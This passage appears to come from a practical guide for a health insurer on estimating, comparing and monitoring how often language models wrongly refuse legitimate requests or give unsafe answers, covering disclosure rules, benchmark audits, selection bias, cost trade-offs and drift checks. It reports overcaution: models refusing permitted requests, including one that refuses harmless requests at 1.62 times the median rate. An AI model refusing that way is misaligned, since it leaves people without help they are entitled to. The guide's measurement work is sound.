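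NIST has two relevant drafts, but both are voluntary, so neither obliges vendors to disclose anything. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first in January 2026. That draft covers how to choose, run and report benchmark tests, and NIST invited comments on it from procurement specialists as well as technical staff.

The second is Amironesei and Dunietz's documentation draft from July. Its model template has eight main fields, and only the one identifying the model is compulsory. The evaluation field is optional and may include test protocols, datasets and results. The dataset template, which a vendor could also use for its test prompts, has a recommended field for what the data contain and how the provider built them. The draft covers only the model and leaves out filters that screen its output. This is a serious omission for deployers, because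 filters can cause a large share of refusals.

*Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in ten jurisdictions, recommends test conditions that resemble real use. For a customer-facing product, that means similar prompts, interactions and tasks. It also recommends comparing automated grades with human ones on a representative sample. However, it mostly covers capability tests and excludes refusal testing, tests of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, and the interpretation of results, which are the parts the insurer needs most.

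European Union law requires providers of general-purpose models to inform the companies that build on them. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to meet that duty. Companies that sign it commit to keeping documentation up to date and giving relevant information to these "downstream providers", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The code's *Model Documentation Form* marks who should receive each item. Vendors give downstream providers their items without being asked, but authorities must request theirs.

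Annex XII of the EU's AI Act lists the minimum information that model vendors must give downstream providers. The list includes the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, where applicable, but not safety test results, counts by category or the mix of prompts. Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also commit to answering, normally within 14 days, requests for further information that a downstream provider needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. An insurer in Europe could argue that it needs category counts for this purpose, though the vendor might disagree.

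The code has a separate chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. According to the International Network, this chapter requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that their results carry over to real conditions. The requirement is for severe, large-scale risks, and the full reports go to the EU's AI Office, so a customer cannot rely on it to learn how often a model will refuse questions about a prescription.

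### How often developers report these details

The largest recent audit suggests that even basic settings are usually missing from public results. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 such results for 5,816 models. Of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. 95.6% lacked the limit on response length, and 93.9% lacked the temperature, which controls how much responses vary.

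In the audit, both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The outside reports gave an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' reports gave none. Some of the missing settings may be available elsewhere, because the collection comes partly from leaderboards and automatic converters. However, the audit's minimum list omits the system prompt and filters, which usually affect refusals more than the limit on response length does.

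Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. Some of those differences could be due to chance, because the threshold ignores sampling error. Only 7.2% of all pairs with reports from more than one party had such a difference. Independent results were more common for safety benchmarks than for general ones, but this is little help with the private tests in system cards, which outsiders cannot run.

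Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 stated explicitly which risks they covered. For 166, the main or only result was the share of responses that passed or failed, typically without an uncertainty interval. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. A customer that reweights pass or fail rates to match its own workload can estimate how many unsafe answers to expect, but not how serious they would be.

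The main findings of these two audits do not include how often developers publish counts by category or explain where their prompts came from. A survey of these practices would be fairly easy, since there are only a few major developers and their system cards are public. It would also give buyers a standard to cite when a vendor claims that nobody discloses this information.

### What to ask for in a contract

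Buyers can ask for more than the public schemes require, either individually or as an industry. Under the NIST documentation draft, any interested party may write a "profile" that makes optional fields compulsory for a particular use or adds new ones. A health insurers' association, for example, could write a profile that requires evaluation results with counts by category and adds a field for filters. Each member could then refer to the profile in its contracts.

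A buyer with little bargaining power should start at the top of this list:

1. The number of prompts and failures in each category, with separate tables for harmful and legitimate prompts, and broken down by language.
2. The source of the prompts and the rule for selecting them, including the selection rate for any group that the vendor oversampled.
3. The model version, system prompt, reasoning settings, filters and fallback behavior in the test, and the number of attempts per prompt.
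4. The grader's instructions, and the shares of real failures it caught and of other responses it wrongly flagged, by category.
5. Permission to test the service with harmful prompts, since a provider's normal terms may forbid them.
6. A run of the vendor's private safety tests in the buyer's configuration before launch, with the results as counts.
7. Notice before any change to the model or its filters, with new results for the categories that the change affects.

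## Choosing between models and checking the estimate after launch

An insurer with estimates for several models will want the one with the lowest estimated failure rate. That model will usually do somewhat worse than its estimate. Every estimate includes some luck, and the lowest probably reflects both a good model and good luck that won't carry over to the live product.

Suppose five models would each wrongly refuse 4% of the insurer's requests, and each estimate is unbiased with a standard error of 0.5 points. The lowest of the five estimates will average about 3.4%. If the insurer chose the model with that estimate, it would staff its phone line for about 3,400 refusals a month and get about 4,000.

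### Picking the lowest rate

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured it on 14 public benchmarks by splitting each benchmark's tasks at random, picking the top model on one half and scoring that model again on the other. The first score was higher than the second by 2.38 percentage points on average. The paper also tested a correction that doesn't need a second half. This method draws many smaller samples of the tasks, finds the top model on each, and measures how much higher that model scores on the sample than on the full set. Scaling this excess to the size of the full set and subtracting it from the top model's score cut the average error to 0.73 points.

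These benchmarks measured abilities such as coding, so the figures for safety rates may differ. Halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks. Many close rankings also mean little. On one coding benchmark with 500 tasks, Xu and colleagues could not tell the top 13 of 173 models apart. An insurer with a few hundred graded responses per model should treat close results as a tie and choose on price or another factor.

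Besides luck, the choice can go wrong because the safest model on one kind of request may not be the safest on another. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, tested this using published results for 44 models on 393 harmful prompts in seven categories. They chose the model with the lowest harm rate on some of the prompts, then compared it with the safest model on the rest. When they split the prompts at random, the chosen model's harm rate was 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points higher, depending on how many models they chose from. When they held out whole categories, the gap was 4.5 to 11.3 points.

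For a choice between two models, the gap depends on how often the choice is wrong and how much worse the wrong model is. With a random split, the choice was wrong 6% of the time, and the wrong model was 4 points worse. With held-out categories, the choice was wrong 21% of the time, and the wrong model was 20 points worse. The largest gap, 11.3 points, comes from choosing among all 44 models. Part of that gap is hindsight, because with so many models, at least one had no harmful responses in each held-out part, but nobody could have known which one beforehand.

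The effect was large on only one of the seven collections of safety results that Bhatti and Vaddina examined. On another, with 87 models and 5,694 prompts, the gap for two models was 0.5 points with held-out categories and 0.02 with a random split. The size of the effect also depends on the grader. The 11.3-point gap comes from counting a response as harmful if either of two graders flagged it, and it falls to 1.2 points with one of those graders alone.

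The model with the lowest harm rate of the 44 also refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate, and only seven models refused more of them. A buyer who compared only harm rates would have chosen this model without seeing its high refusal rate for legitimate users.

The remedy is to choose the model using one set of responses and estimate its behavior using another. The insurer could split its graded responses in half, but it is more efficient to use all of them for the choice and then grade a fresh sample from the winner alone. A fresh random sample removes the effect of that luck from the estimate, but it does not show how the model handles new kinds of request. To check that, the insurer can leave out a topic or the most recent month when choosing, then see whether the same model still comes first on the omitted part.

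### Weighing the two failures by cost

The insurer can compare models on both failures at once by putting a price on each failure. Suppose a wrongful refusal leads to a phone call that costs $5, and the insurer has these estimates for three models.

| Model | Wrongful refusals a month | Unsafe answers a month | Monthly cost at $1,000 per unsafe answer | Monthly cost at $5,000 per unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
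| A | 3,700 | 4 | $22,500 | $38,500 |
| B | 1,200 | 10 | $16,000 | $56,000 |
| C | 400 | 40 | $42,000 | $202,000 |

Few firms know exactly what an unsafe answer costs them, but the insurer needs only a rough estimate to choose a model. Model A's 2,500 additional refusals cost $12,500 more than B's, but A gives six fewer unsafe answers. A is the better choice if an unsafe answer costs more than $12,500 / 6, or about $2,100. C would be best only if an unsafe answer cost less than about $130, which is implausibly low for a health insurer.

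Counts of 4 and 10 unsafe answers would be compatible with equal underlying rates even if the insurer had graded a full month of responses from both models without error. If the rates were equal, B would be cheaper whatever price the insurer put on an unsafe answer. The insurer might still pay the extra $12,500 a month for A as a precaution, but A may not be any safer.

Refusing to help a member in distress could do far more than $5 of harm, so the insurer should give that category its own dollar figure or set a maximum refusal rate that applies regardless of savings elsewhere.

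### Why an estimate expires

An estimate describes one workload, one model and one configuration, and all of them change. Members' questions change with the seasons. The firm edits its system prompt, perhaps to fix an unrelated complaint. The vendor can retune a filter, as Anthropic did when it cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks, and not every vendor announces such changes.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined what nine model providers disclose about changes after release. Five documented how customers can request a fixed version of a model. Only two published which version each general model name currently points to. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the provider is serving the model described in its safety documents. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while it moved the service to newer models. A deployer should request a fixed version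 where it can, but the vendor may still change the filters or routing around that version.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) checked 189 model endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. All but three involved open-weight models, which many companies host. The check sends a single letter and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the next token. It costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but works only if the API returns those probabilities, as 23% of the endpoints on one large gateway did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's output.

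The insurer can use such checks to detect that something has changed, but not to determine whether refusals have changed. The checks would probably also miss a retuned medical filter, because a single letter contains nothing that would trigger the filter.

A model's rate of misbehavior can change even when its name stays the same. Williams and colleagues measured how much weekly rates in ChatGPT varied within each deployment and from one deployment to the next. For the median behavior, the variation within a deployment was larger than the change between models. OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments, so users and their requests did not cause all of the variation. Chance probably contributed too, since many of the behaviors are rare. Above the 75th percentile, the pattern reversed, and the largest changes came with new models. The comparison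 left out GPT-5.4 because its data covered too short a period. Still, a firm that rechecks its estimate only when a new model arrives could miss changes as large as those a typical release brings.

### A monthly check

The insurer can keep its estimate current with a routine that takes a few days a month:

1. Before the month starts, write down the forecast for each category, with the model version, the system prompt and the filter settings.
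2. Draw a random sample of 1,000 legitimate requests, spread over the whole month.
3. Grade the responses with the same grader and the same instructions every time.
4. Compare the result with an alarm limit that the insurer fixed in advance.

A common choice for the limit is three standard errors above the forecast. With a forecast of 3.7%,

limit = 3.7% + 3 × √(0.037 × 0.963 / 1,000) = 3.7% + 3 × 0.6% = 5.5%

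The insurer would therefore investigate if it found 55 or more refusals. If the true rate stayed at 3.7%, that would happen by chance in about 0.3% of months. The forecast also has a standard error of 0.49 points, so a first result just above 5.5% may only mean that the forecast was a little low. Allowing for both sources of error raises the limit for the first month to about 6.0%. A lower limit of 1.9% is also useful, because a sudden fall in refusals may mean that a filter has stopped working.

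The alarm detects large changes faster than small ones. If the true rate doubled to about 7.5%, the first monthly sample would almost certainly exceed the limit. If it rose to 5%, which would mean 1,300 more refusals a month, each sample would have only about a one-in-four chance of exceeding it. A second rule, such as an alarm after two months in a row above 4.9%, helps detect slower rises.

The overall rate can also hide a serious change in a small category. If the model began refusing 60% of distress requests instead of 6%, the total would rise by only about half a point. The insurer should therefore grade an extra 100 distress requests a month and set a separate limit for their refusal rate. A limit three standard errors above the 6% forecast would be about 13%.

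Unsafe answers need a different alarm, because 1,000 random responses will rarely include one. The insurer can have staff read every response that a machine grader flags and count those they confirm as unsafe. If they normally confirm one a month, they would find five or more by chance in about 0.4% of months. Staff should look into each confirmed case, even when the monthly count is below five.

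Alongside the fresh sample, the insurer should rerun a fixed set of old requests, such as the 700 from its paired test. Since these requests never change, any difference beyond the usual randomness must come from the model, the configuration or the grader. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, recommends testing every update on both a fixed set and a fresh one. It also proposes measuring drift as the share of requests whose outcome changed. If an update made the model refuse 14 requests it used to answer and answer 14 it used to refuse, the refusal rate would stay the same, but the drift would be 28 in 700, or 4%. This measure doesn't capture changes in content when the model still answers, so someone should also read a few of the responses.

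The fixed set is useful both before and after a change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes an automatic gate for updates. If an update fails the deployer's safety and performance tests, the gate blocks it until someone reviews it. A gate works for the insurer's own prompt edits and for a move to a new model version, but it cannot stop a change that the vendor makes on its own servers.

The grader can change too, especially if it is a model behind an API. The insurer should keep a few hundred old, human-labeled responses and have the grader mark them again each month. If the insurer has to replace the grader, it should regrade old responses with the new one to keep earlier and later rates comparable. OpenAI did this when it changed its graders and recalculated GPT-5's scores on its hard prompts.

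### Explaining a missed forecast

When a result passes the limit, the insurer needs to know why, because each cause calls for a different response. Write *w* and *r* for a category's share and refusal rate in the forecast, *w*′ and *r*′ for its actual share and rate in the new month, and *g*′ for the rate the grader reported. Then

reported rate − forecast = sum of (*w*′ − *w*) × *r* + sum of *w*′ × (*r*′ − *r*) + sum of *w*′ × (*g*′ − *r*′)

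The first two sums are the change in mix and the change within categories, as in the comparison with the vendor's figure, and the third is the grader's error. Suppose the grader's figure is 6.6% in a month when the forecast was 3.7%, and staff then regrade enough responses to estimate the actual rates.

| Category | Share, forecast | Share, new month | Rate, forecast | Actual rate, new month | Rate the grader reported |
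|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | 82% | 76% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Health | 17% | 23% | 20% | 24% | 24% |
| Personal distress | 1% | 1% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Health questions made up a larger share of members' requests, which accounts for 1.2 points of the miss. The higher refusal rate on those questions accounts for 0.9 points, and the grader's false alarms on administrative requests account for 0.8. The true rate is about 5.8%, so the insurer needs more phone staff, though fewer than the grader's figure suggests. It should also correct the grader and find out whether the vendor's filter or its own prompt has changed.

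The insurer should check that the change on health questions is real before it complains to the vendor. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 230 health questions, and the forecast rate came from only 276. With samples that small, a rise from 20% to 24% could easily be chance. Grading another 1,000 health responses would help, and so would using the fixed set.

An apparent change of mix can be a fault in the data. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a conventional model, not a language model, that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. They lowered the recorded activity of users in two ways. In one, the data contained more users who really were inactive. In the other, a simulated database fault recorded zero activity for half of the users, although those users were as active as before.

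They then used reweighting to estimate the model's accuracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, without looking at the new outcomes. When the users had changed, the estimate was off by 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming that nothing had changed. When the data were faulty, reweighting was off by 0.16 and the assumption of no change by 0.09. Reweighting had treated active users with missing records as inactive, and inactive users are more likely to leave. It was impossible to tell from the recorded activity alone whether the users had changed or the data were faulty.

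Leest and colleagues propose recording what happens at each step of the data pipeline, so that engineers can see which step failed. They then reproduce the fault on older data with known outcomes, and adjust separately for changes among the users. In their experiments with simulated faults, handling the fault and the user changes separately generally gave better estimates.

The insurer's logs could fail in a similar way. If a software update dropped all but the last message of each conversation, the classifier might label "what about the other one?" as administrative when the member was asking about a medicine. The share of health requests would seem to fall, and reweighting to the new mix would make the forecast too low. Before changing any weights, the insurer should check whether the average number of messages per record, the share of empty fields or the number of documents returned per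 search changed suddenly on a particular day. If so, it should fix the fault and draw a new sample before revising the forecast.
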